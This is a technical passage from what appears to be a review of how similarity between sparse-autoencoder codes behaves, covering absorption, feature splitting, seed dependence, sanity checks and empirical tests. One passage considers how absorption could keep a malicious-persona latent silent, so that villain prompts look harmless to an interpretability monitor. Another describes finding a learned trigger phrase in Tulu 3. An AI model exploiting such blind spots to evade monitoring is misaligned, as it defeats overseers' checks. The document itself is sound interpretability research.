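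The local formula would predict this. A tenfold difference in variance means the easy feature varies about 3.2 times as much in length. If both features affect their outputs equally, the network must be about 3.2 times as sensitive to a change of a given length in the hard feature. Euclidean distance includes the difference in size but not the compensating difference in sensitivity.

Networks tend to represent easy features more strongly than difficult ones, and common features more strongly than rare ones. Features present in 10% of the training data accounted for less of the variance in the activations than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the network learned them all almost perfectly. The bias towards easy features is not universal, since some image networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour even though shape was harder to learn.

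Methods that simplify activations can lose the smaller features. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. Ordinary SAEs might have the same problem, because minimising squared error favours features with high variance.

Variance may matter more for transfer than for current behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these networks' activations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. A feature's size was therefore a poor guide to how much the original network used it, but a better guide to what later training would pick up. The original network stayed fixed in this experiment, whereas fine-tuning a language model also changes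 its activations.

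## How sparse-autoencoder features are compared, and what goes wrong

A feature's size is a poor guide to how much the model uses it, so a researcher may prefer to compare SAE codes and leave out latents that are irrelevant to the question. Researchers can compare codes in several ways, which differ in how they handle aggregation and interference.

### The measures in use

Let $a$ and $a'$ be the codes of two inputs. The most direct approach applies the usual distance to the codes instead of the activations:

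$$\|a - a'\|^2 = \sum_j (a_j - a'_j)^2$$

This formula has no cross terms, so it removes interference if every latent matches one feature. It doesn't remove aggregation, because each latent that differs still adds its own term. The same is true of the cosine similarity between codes, which lies between 0 and 1 because latent activations are normally nonnegative.

Another option is to ignore strengths and compare the active sets. With $S$ as the set of latents whose activation exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, the Jaccard overlap is the number of latents active on both inputs divided by the number active on at least one:

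$$S = \{j : a_j > \varepsilon\} \qquad\qquad J(S, S') = \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}$$

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses this measure on ordinary neurons and sets it to 1 when both sets are empty. The study averages the overlap over 8,192 pairs of inputs from the same group and 8,192 pairs from different groups, and takes the gap between the averages as a sign that the groups rely on different neurons. The same procedure works for SAE latents. Jaccard overlap prevents one very strong latent from dominating the result, but it is still a form of aggregation, since every active latent counts equally. (Researchers also use the Jaccard index to compare two latents, by the sets of inputs on which each is active.)

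Finally, a researcher can restrict the distance to a chosen set $T$ of latents:

$$\sum_{j \in T} (a_j - a'_j)^2$$

Of these measures, only this one removes the aggregation of background features. Interference can still affect it if overlapping directions cause the encoder to estimate the chosen latents' activations incorrectly.

### The earlier example with a perfect SAE

In the earlier example, inputs A, B and C share 10 features, each has 10 more of its own, and only A and C have the target. Suppose a perfect SAE gives each feature one latent with the correct strength. Then 31 latents are active on at least one of A and B, and 10 of them are active on both. For A and C, 11 of 31 are active on both. The last column of the table shows what happens if the SAE instead represents the target with two latents that are active in different contexts, one on A and the other on C.

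| Measure | A–B | A–C, one target latent | A–C, two target latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between codes | 21 | 20 | 22 |
| Cosine between codes | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Expected squared distance between activations | 21 | 20 | 20.2 |

With one target latent, all the whole-code measures put A slightly closer to C than to B, but the target barely affects them. If B shared one more background feature with A in place of one of its own, its Jaccard overlap with A would be 11/30, or 0.37, and B would be closer to A than C is. Comparing only the target latent separates the pairs completely, because it is equally active on A and C and inactive on B, so the improvement comes from selecting that latent.

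When the target has two latents, A and C no longer share any target latent, and all three code measures reverse the order. In the last row, the two latents are assumed to have decoder directions with a cosine of 0.9. Their difference then adds only 0.2 to the squared distance between the activations, so A is still expected to be closer to C. Random interference would reverse the order in about 23% of cases in 1,000 dimensions, up from 18%. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can even have the same decoder direction and never be active on the same input, in an SAE that reconstructs every activation exactly.

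Restricting the distance to the target doesn't automatically solve this. If the researcher has found only the latent active on A, B and C look equally far from A. If the researcher has found both latents but compares them separately, A differs from C by 2 and from B by 1. Adding the two activations before comparing gives the right answer, but the researcher has to know that the latents belong together.

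### Thresholds, fixed-size codes and pooling

The rule that decides when a latent is active also affects the comparison. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent outputs zero when its pre-activation is below a learned threshold and the full pre-activation when it is above. If the threshold is 0.5, pre-activations of 0.49 and 0.51 become activations of 0 and 0.51, so a tiny difference between two inputs produces a large difference between their codes, and the two inputs have different sets of active latents.

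Interference can also push latents over the threshold. Suppose an encoder estimates each coefficient by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction. With 20 active features and random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the estimates for inactive features vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the SAE has 100,000 latents and a threshold of 0.5, about 20 latents would be active by mistake, as many as are active correctly. In 4,096 dimensions, there would be practically none. A trained encoder can do better than plain projection, but a code measure without cross terms can still be affected by interference.

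A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. If two such codes have $m$ active latents in common, their Jaccard overlap is $m/(2k - m)$, so for a fixed $k$ it depends only on $m$. This removes the variation caused by some inputs having more features than others. However, with $k = 20$, the SAE can't represent all 21 features of A and might drop the target. Adding a strong, unrelated feature to a prompt can turn off a weak latent whose own feature hasn't changed, and a simple prompt may activate latents that correspond to nothing in it. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch during training and use one global threshold at inference, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs.

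A prompt has many tokens, each with its own code, so the researcher must choose one token or pool the codes. Suppose the target latent is active with strength 1 on one token out of 100. Averaging over tokens reduces its value to 0.01, which contributes 0.0001 to a squared distance, whereas taking the maximum keeps the value at 1. But maximum pooling, like taking the union of active sets, makes the result depend on prompt length. A latent that is active on 1% of tokens, independently, would appear somewhere in 18% of 20-token prompts and 87% of 200-token prompts.

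To compare latents from two SAEs, Suvorikova and colleagues multiply the latents' activations at each token and average the products over the document, which avoids some of these problems. This works because both SAEs process the same tokens, whereas the tokens of two different prompts usually don't line up.

### Splitting and composed latents

The split target is an example of feature splitting, in which one latent of a small SAE becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites examples including a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) that became separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text.

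Their own experiments cover eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The number of active latents per token changed little, from 35 in the smallest SAE to 44 in the largest, so the average latent was active on 4.6% of tokens in the smallest but only 0.045% in the largest. Two inputs tend to share fewer latents in a larger SAE simply because its latents are more specific, so a Jaccard overlap of 0.3 doesn't mean the same thing in a small SAE as in a large one.

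Larger SAEs also combine features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three shapes in three colours. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two. A larger one could have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with just one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger set because fewer latents are active on each input.

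With six latents, a blue square shares one latent with a blue circle and none with a red triangle. With nine, it shares none with either, and its code is equally far from both. The distance between the reconstructed activations still reflects the shared colour, because the decoder directions for "blue square" and "blue circle" overlap.

To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. It broke the direction for "Einstein" into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. However, the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the combinations leave out much about them.

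Splitting can also leave an SAE with near-duplicates, which have the opposite effect on distance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) groups the latents of image-model SAEs into a hierarchy. In one type of SAE, about 1,700 latents for CLIP and 700 for DINO had a Jaccard overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling. If two latents respond to the same feature on the same inputs, a Jaccard overlap counts that feature twice. The study notes that redundant latents are hard to distinguish from merely very similar ones.

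### Absorption

In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over the role of a general one on some inputs. An SAE might have a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the SAE can leave the general latent off, and so activate one fewer latent, by making the "lion" latent represent the initial letter as well.

For example, suppose "lion" has one feature for its initial L and another for its meaning, "lamp" shares the first feature but has a different meaning feature, and "cat" has only a meaning feature. If all features have strength 1 and the code is correct, the squared distance between codes is 2 from "lion" to "lamp" and 3 from "lion" to "cat". With absorption, one latent represents both features of "lion", with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ if its decoder direction has length 1. The squared distances become 4 and 3, so "lion"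 is now closer to "cat" than to "lamp". Absorption doesn't change the distances between the reconstructed activations.

A researcher who looks only at the latent for words that start with L would conclude that "lion" and "cat" match and that "lamp" is different. This failure is more worrying than an obviously noisy latent because the latent can be right on most inputs and wrong on a particular group. If a malicious-persona latent stayed off whenever the SAE had a latent for a specific villain, prompts with that villain would look harmless. The available examples don't show how often absorption affects such latents.

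### Dependence on the random seed

Training starts from random weights, and different starting points can produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same data in the same order and matched their latents one to one. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. The shared fraction was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

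Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents had clear interpretations, so they weren't all failures of training. SAEs with a ReLU and an ordinary sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK ones, and overlap fell as the number of latents increased.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* compares latents by the tokens they are active on instead of by their weights. Between two SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with different seeds, 68% of the latents in one had no match in the other with a Jaccard overlap above 0.1. Rare latents inflate this figure, because two small sets of tokens can easily fail to overlap.

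When two SAEs learn different latents, the distances they give between inputs may not differ as much. The SAEs could divide the same information differently and still largely agree on which prompts are close. A measure that uses a single latent is more sensitive to the choice of SAE, because another SAE may not contain that latent at all. Paulo and Belrose's results are a good reason to repeat any such comparison with SAEs trained with several seeds and check whether the pairs stay in the same order.

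### The wrong sparsity level

The person training an SAE must also choose how many latents are active on average, a number known as L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested the effect of this choice on synthetic data with five features, of which two were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for four of the features came to include part of the fifth, with a positive sign if the fifth tended to occur with those four and a negative sign if it tended not to.

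All the feature directions in this experiment were orthogonal, so the activations contained no interference. The SAE introduced the mixing by learning correlations between the features. This mixing could affect even a distance computed only on the target latent. If the latent responds with strength 1 to the target and 0.3 to a correlated background feature, two inputs that both have the target will differ by 0.3 on that latent when only one has the background feature.

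A larger experiment used 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct features and the same L0 limit had an error of 4.88. Minimising the error therefore pushes training away from the correct features when L0 is too low. Setting L0 too high also mixed features, although many latents were still correct.

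Nobody knows the correct L0, the average number of latents active per token, for an SAE trained on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from how strongly decoder directions project onto arbitrary activations. These projections should be weak when each latent represents one feature. Their estimate for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B was around 200, and small groups of latents also predicted known concepts best near that L0. Many openly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. There may be no single best value, because at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

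### Dense latents and continuous features

Some latents are active on 10 to 50% of tokens, although SAEs are trained to produce sparse codes. These dense latents affect many comparisons. A latent active on 30% of inputs has a 42% chance of being active on exactly one of two randomly chosen inputs, compared with 0.2% for a latent active on 0.1% of inputs. At equal strength, the dense latent would contribute about 200 times as much to the average squared distance.

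Dropping all dense latents would discard real information, according to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. When the dense latents' directions were removed from Gemma 2 2B's activations and a new SAE was trained on what remained, almost no dense latents appeared, so they seem to come from the model and not from the training procedure. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others regulate how uncertain the model's prediction is. For a researcher studying personas, these are background features, and position could easily differ between two prompts.

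Most dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, one for the positive half of a line and one for the negative half. These pairs distort distances between codes. If one input has a value of 0.1 on the line and another has −0.1, their activations are close, but each input activates a different latent. Jaccard overlap counts two mismatches, the same as it would for values of 10 and −10.

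The meaning of a dense latent can also depend on the text. One pair of latents seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The study steered the model towards one latent of a pair and asked a language model which latent the resulting text matched. For the 11 clearest pairs, the answer was "unclear" in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same context and 53 to 80% when they came from other contexts. Two prompts that share a dense latent may therefore be about different subjects.

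Continuous features create a related problem. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points on a circle and found that they covered it with many latents, each active on a short arc. Two points share latents if they are very close, but none if they are farther apart than the width of an arc. If an SAE covered the circle of months this way, January could share no latents with either March or August, even though the raw distances still reflect calendar order.

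These latents also take up space in the dictionary. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, because most of the latents went to one continuous feature. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real models. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped adding latents to the circle early.

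### What the code leaves out

An SAE doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly, so an activation equals its reconstruction plus an error, $h = \hat{h} + e$. A distance between codes ignores $e$. In the main experiments of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), trained SAEs explained between 81 and 89% of the variance in the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. By the earlier relation between variance and squared distance, the average squared distance between the errors of two random inputs is roughly 11 to 19% of the average squared distance between their activations. In the A, B, C example, the target accounted for 5% of the squared distance, so the error could contain the target and several other features of the same size.

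A comparison by Leask and colleagues shows that some of the error comes from features the SAE has no latent for. An SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and an SAE with 768 latents had no equivalent. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, twice the increase in the larger SAE's error. Other latents that appeared only in the larger SAE showed a similar pattern. If an SAE has no latent for the target feature, no choice of latents can recover that feature cleanly, though the raw activation still contains it. The GPT-2 experiments in the previous section indicated that the missing part can also affect the model's output.

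### The 2026 sanity checks

The failures so far concern particular latents. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about whether SAEs recover the features at all. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features with random directions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

Korznikov and colleagues first made all features equally common. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while three other types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. The researchers then made some features much more common than others, as is likely in real data. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost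 exclusively the most common ones.

This test is harder than recovering features from a language model would be if the model really had 20 active features in thousands of dimensions. The compressed-sensing formula from earlier, $k \ln(n/k)$, gives 101 for these settings, about the same as the number of dimensions, so the features are very crowded. TopK still succeeded when the features were equally common, so that version of the problem was solvable. When frequencies were unequal, the rarest features appeared about three times per million samples, so it isn't surprising that the SAEs missed them. The bias towards common features is the main concern for a similarity measure, because the feature that safety researchers are looking for may well be rare.

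With real models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that had some weights fixed or constrained. One version had fixed random decoder directions. Another had a fixed random encoder, so training set only the thresholds and the decoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

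| SAE | Variance explained | Concept prediction, one latent | Concept prediction, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Concept prediction tests how accurately a few latents identify a property such as sentiment or language, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. In a separate test, a language model described latents and used the descriptions to predict when they would be active. Trained SAEs scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88.

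Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that simple baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline matches the trained SAE in every column of the table. Across all their layers and models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for prediction from one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. But the gaps were often small, which is still a problem for anyone who uses these scores as evidence that an SAE has found real features.

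The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can still change substantially during training. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature orthogonal to that starting point. The encoder was also trained, both in this version and in the one with a frozen decoder.

The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for comparing codes, because the encoder alone determines which latents are active. Its best single latents scored 0.64 on concept prediction, a gain over guessing about 60% as large as the trained SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results partly to dictionary size, because among tens of thousands of random latents, some will correlate with almost any concept. A researcher who picks a target latent from labelled examples could therefore find a convincing one by chance, and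 should test it on new examples with different background features.

Researchers who develop SAEs seem not to have published a direct reply to the paper. They have responded to a similar result in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often score similarly to SAEs trained on real models. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted this result but thought that the automated method for describing latents partly explained it.

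That response partly blames the tests, and a later audit supports this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined the widely used SAEBench tests and found two of them too unreliable to use. The others were noisier and worse at telling good SAEs from bad ones than researchers had assumed. If a test can barely distinguish SAEs of different quality, it provides weaker evidence against trained SAEs when a random baseline scores well, and also weaker evidence for a trained SAE that scores well. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

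Comparisons of whole codes need the same control. Thousands of random projections with a threshold will usually give similar codes to activations that point in similar directions, even though none of the latents represents a feature. If SAE codes predict a model's behaviour, a researcher should check that they predict it better than both the raw activations and the codes from an SAE with a frozen random encoder.

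## Tests of whether sparse-autoencoder similarity predicts more

Researchers have used SAE codes to predict which words people group together, which texts are alike and how fine-tuning changes a model's performance. A clean test would change only the similarity measure and keep the model, layer and inputs the same. Otherwise a better score could come from a larger model or a better clustering method. Only some published comparisons are controlled this way.

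### Human categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2026) examined whether language models organise concepts as people do. It used data from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how typical each member of a category is. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Judged by cosine similarity, the models broadly recovered the categories but hardly reflected the typicality ratings.

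Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the analysis with active sets. They put each word into the sentence "This is a ___." and recorded the activations at the word's tokens. For the baseline, they averaged these activations and computed cosine similarities. For the SAE measure, they collected every latent that was active on any of the word's tokens and computed the Jaccard overlap between the sets for two words. They then clustered the words into as many groups as there are human categories and scored each clustering by adjusted mutual information, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories.

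The table shows the scores at each measure's best layer. Bolik and colleagues tried six types of SAE on each Gemma model, two each on GPT-2 and Llama, and one on Mistral.

| Model | Cosine between activations | Jaccard overlap, best SAE type | Jaccard overlap, worst SAE type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0.379 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.391 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.466 | 0.367 |
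| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.461 | 0.357 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.444 | 0.271 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.304 | 0.218 | 0.217 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.297 | 0.295 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 | 0.289 |

Cosine similarity beat SAE similarity in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and SAE type. The best of six SAE types beat cosine similarity in the three largest Gemma models, but choosing the best type after seeing the scores favours the SAEs. Whole active sets therefore recovered human categories about as well as raw activations in the Gemma models, but clearly less well in GPT-2 and Llama.

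For every Gemma model and dictionary size, SAEs with about 60 to 150 active latents per token scored higher than SAEs with about 10 to 20. This may be partly because having fewer active latents makes the ranking coarser. If two words have 10 active latents each, their Jaccard overlap can take only 11 different values.

The experiment replaces activations with SAE codes and also replaces cosine, which uses all the strengths, with Jaccard overlap, which ignores how active each latent is. The lower scores may therefore be due as much to discarding strengths as to using SAEs. Measuring the cosine between SAE codes would have helped to separate the two changes.

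Bolik and colleagues ranked the members of each category by their similarity to the category's name and compared the rankings with human typicality ratings. For most categories, the rank correlations fluctuated around zero with both SAE and cosine similarity. The SAE ranking agreed much better with the cosine ranking at the same layer than with the human ratings, though far from perfectly. This is unsurprising because the encoder computes the SAE code from the same activation.

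### What happens when a noun gains an adjective

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if each latent stood for one property, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should activate some new latents and leave the existing ones active. The new active set would be roughly the union of the sets for the two words.

Bolik and colleagues first checked that SAEs can behave this way. They generated synthetic activations in 50 dimensions from up to 100 features, trained SAEs on them, and then gave the SAEs one or two features at a time. The latents active on a pair of features usually matched the union of the latents active on each feature alone, with overlaps typically between 0.8 and 1. With up to 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the match was poor for SAEs with far too few latents but good for wide enough SAEs, including some with fewer latents than features.

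The toy data were easy because the feature directions were nearly orthogonal, which kept interference low, and the features occurred independently, so no correlations encouraged absorption. A good match also doesn't prove that the SAE found the features. Very narrow SAEs sometimes scored well, probably because they gave many different inputs the same coarse pattern of latents.

For the test on real models, Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences that started with a noun and added up to five adjectives, such as colours, sizes and conditions. They compared active sets only at the noun's tokens. If $S_0$ is the active set for the plain noun and $S_k$ is the active set after $k$ adjectives, the lost-latent rate is

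$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}$$

which is the share of the noun's original latents that are no longer active. Under the union hypothesis it would be zero. The measured rates were typically between 20 and 60%. They were lower in early layers, and in deep layers a single adjective switched off about half of the latents. Going from one adjective to five added roughly another 20 percentage points.

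Suppose a noun activates 50 latents, and adding an adjective switches off 40% of them and activates 20 new ones. The noun with and without the adjective then shares 30 of 70 latents, a Jaccard overlap of 0.43. Adding one harmless adjective to a prompt could therefore greatly reduce its similarity to the original under a measure based on active sets.

Interference could explain some of the loss if the directions added by the adjective push other latents below their thresholds. Bolik and colleagues tested this by adding random combinations of decoder directions to the noun's activation. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, combinations with positive weights switched off a share of latents comparable to that switched off by real adjectives. But the losses from real adjectives increased with depth and the artificial losses did not, so interference is unlikely to be the main cause.

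Absorption could also explain the lost latents, with a specific latent for yellow objects taking over from a general one. The Gemma SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, whose training is meant to reduce absorption, but they lost latents at similar rates to the others. This is only weak evidence against absorption, because the other types of SAE were trained on different models.

When Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier layers of Gemma 3 270M, they found that about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active before, mostly on the noun. At the layer where these latents disappeared, about 80% had pre-activations close to zero, so the adjective had weakened them without pushing them strongly negative. In Mistral, by contrast, nearly all such latents had strongly negative pre-activations.

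The SAE may have represented the shovel correctly despite these losses, because adding an adjective also changes the word before the noun and the noun's position in the sentence, and some latents respond to such changes. The first adjective caused the largest loss, which fits this explanation. Bolik and colleagues didn't report how far the raw activations moved, so the experiment can't show whether active sets are less stable than raw distances. It does show that the active set at one token is an unreliable list of the properties of the thing the token names.

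### Companies with similar business

In *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders*, Molinari, Shao and colleagues (2025) report a clear advantage for SAEs on longer texts. They ran company descriptions from 27,888 annual reports from 1996 to 2020 through Llama 3.1 8B with an SAE of 131,072 latents. They summed each latent's activation over all tokens in a description, reduced the result to 4,000 principal components, and computed cosine distances. They then put companies in the same cluster if a chain of sufficiently similar companies connected them.

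Molinari and colleagues tested the clusters by measuring how closely the monthly share returns of companies in the same cluster moved together. The average correlation was 0.359 for the SAE clusters, 0.219 for the best text embeddings, 0.231 for the US securities regulator's industry codes and 0.161 for the whole set of companies. A version of the SAE method that chose its similarity cut-off using only data from the preceding five years reached 0.385, so tuning on later data does not explain the advantage.

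The clustering method might explain some of the gap between 0.359 and 0.219. For the embeddings, Molinari and colleagues reduced each text to six or seven dimensions and then used a different algorithm, which produced between 10 and 49 clusters. For the SAE codes, they chose a cut-off that maximised the correlation of returns. A strict cut-off kept only close matches together, and the correlation fell towards the average for all companies as the cut-off loosened. Because the two methods differed in how tightly they could group companies, the gap does not measure how much better the SAE codes are.

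There is also no baseline that uses Llama's raw activations. The embeddings came from other models, two of them much smaller than Llama, so the result may only reflect that Llama represents businesses better. It still supports using whole codes, because the 4,000 components retained about 90% of the codes' variance and no one selected latents by subject. It shows that distance between whole codes can carry useful information about similarity, but not whether the SAE added any of that information.

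Molinari and colleagues also report that the main SAE method did better than the best embeddings in simulated trading, with a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 12.18 versus 10.57. But the version with the five-year window scored 9.69, and the simulation assumed that trades cost nothing.

Investors might want to know why two companies count as similar, which is one reason to use an SAE here. To find out, Molinari and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the distances within a cluster changed. In the median cluster, 5% of the latents accounted for at least half of the effect. That is about 6,500 of the 131,072 latents, so an explanation that listed them all would be long, although Molinari and colleagues describe the result as very sparse. With the five-year window the figure was 1%, or about 1,300 latents. The individual latents were fairly easy to interpret.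 In an automated test of their descriptions, the latents that mattered in the most clusters scored 80%, compared with 51% for random descriptions.

### Searching and clustering by a chosen property

Jiang, Sun and colleagues make more use of the option to select latents in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and used an SAE with 65,536 latents, recording each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. A language model wrote a short description of each latent, so a user interested in tone could keep only the latents with descriptions related to tone and compare texts on those.

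In one test, Jiang and colleagues used 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they were about the past or the future. By choosing suitable latents, they could cluster the paragraphs by each property separately. Ordinary text embeddings kept grouping the paragraphs by topic, as did embeddings that accept an instruction about what to compare.

They then clustered 1,000 solutions to school maths problems. The ordinary embeddings separated the solutions by content, such as money or counting objects. The SAE method, using 500 latents related to step-by-step reasoning, separated them by how they were written, such as whether they used words like "first" and "then" or connectives like "so" and "since". To check the clusters, they had a language model assign each solution to a cluster using only the clusters' descriptions. Its assignments matched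 the original ones for 55 to 75% of the solutions in the three SAE clusters, and for 42%, 94% and 98% in the three clusters from ordinary embeddings.

The SAE clusters were, on average, less distinct by this measure. They were useful because they grouped the solutions by the property the user had asked about, which gave the user more control but did not improve accuracy.

The search experiments did show some gains in accuracy. Jiang and colleagues assembled six collections of 10,000 texts and wrote 30 to 50 queries for each, about properties such as tone or style of reasoning. For each query, they found latents with matching descriptions and ranked the texts by a weighted sum of those latents' activations. The SAE method generally matched or beat the alternatives, which included several commercial text embeddings. It did best on chat responses and similar texts, which resemble the SAE's training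 data. Combining it with the strongest alternative worked better than either method alone.

One query was for texts in which a model was stuck in a repetitive loop. The ordinary embeddings returned a text that discussed such loops, while the SAE method returned one that repeated itself, because one of the latents responded to repetition. Safety researchers need this kind of distinction to find deceptive text without also collecting discussions of deception.

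The search method, however, scores texts on latents that match a written query, so it resembles a set of detectors and doesn't compute a distance between two codes. Jiang and colleagues point out that SAEs, unlike ordinary embeddings, are not optimised for similarity. They mainly compare against separate embedding models, so part of the improvement could again come from using a 70-billion-parameter model to process the texts.

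Jiang and colleagues also used the codes to find an unintended trigger in Tulu 3, an openly available language model. In a sample of 10,000 examples from its training data, latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a latent for hope in the responses. Those responses contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers wrote new prompts and found that Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, especially on problems with several parts and a named character. Some coding problems with those properties also triggered it, even though the phrase came from the maths examples.

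This is a prediction about behaviour, and like the inoculation experiments, it concerns how to find the prompts that bring out a trained habit. It depended on knowing which properties occurred together, and an overall similarity between prompts would not have shown that. A person also had to inspect the examples and design the new prompts.

### Activations before and after fine-tuning

SAEs can also be used to compare a model's activations on the same text before and after training. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school maths (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. Tool calling had 50 training examples, and the other tasks had 2,000 each. Chopra then compared activations from before and after fine-tuning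 token by token, both directly and through an SAE trained on the original model.

The raw activations hardly changed direction. Their average cosine similarity never fell below 0.960 in the three layers Chopra examined. The SAE codes changed much more, with a cosine as low as 0.557. Chopra concludes that the stable raw activations hide substantial changes in meaning.

But a sparse code would diverge faster than the raw activations even if its latents meant nothing, because small changes move many latents across their thresholds. To estimate the size of this effect, suppose an encoder has 262,144 random directions and activates the roughly 45 latents with the highest pre-activations. (Chopra used a kind of SAE designed for about 30 to 60 active latents.) Suppose also that the pre-activations are normally distributed, and that the correlation between their values before and after fine-tuning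 equals the cosine between the raw activations. The last column of the table shows the predicted cosine between codes at layer 22, where the measured codes diverged most.

| Task | Cosine between activations | Cosine between SAE codes | Expected from a random sparse code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.960 | 0.557 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.968 | 0.708 | 0.65 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.980 | 0.707 | 0.72 |
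| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 | 0.70 |

The SAE codes diverged about as much as random codes would, or less. For MultiNLI, the calculation gives 0.88 and 0.83 at the two earlier layers, where Chopra measured 0.874 and 0.830. The assumptions are crude, and such close agreement is partly luck. But the gap between a raw cosine of 0.96 and a code cosine of 0.56 is not, by itself, evidence of a hidden change in meaning.

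A raw cosine of 0.96 may also indicate less similarity than it seems to. In the Gemma 3 model that Li and colleagues studied, every prompt had a cosine of at least 0.95 with the average training prompt. If Chopra's model is similar, fine-tuning could have moved an activation about as far as a change of prompt would.

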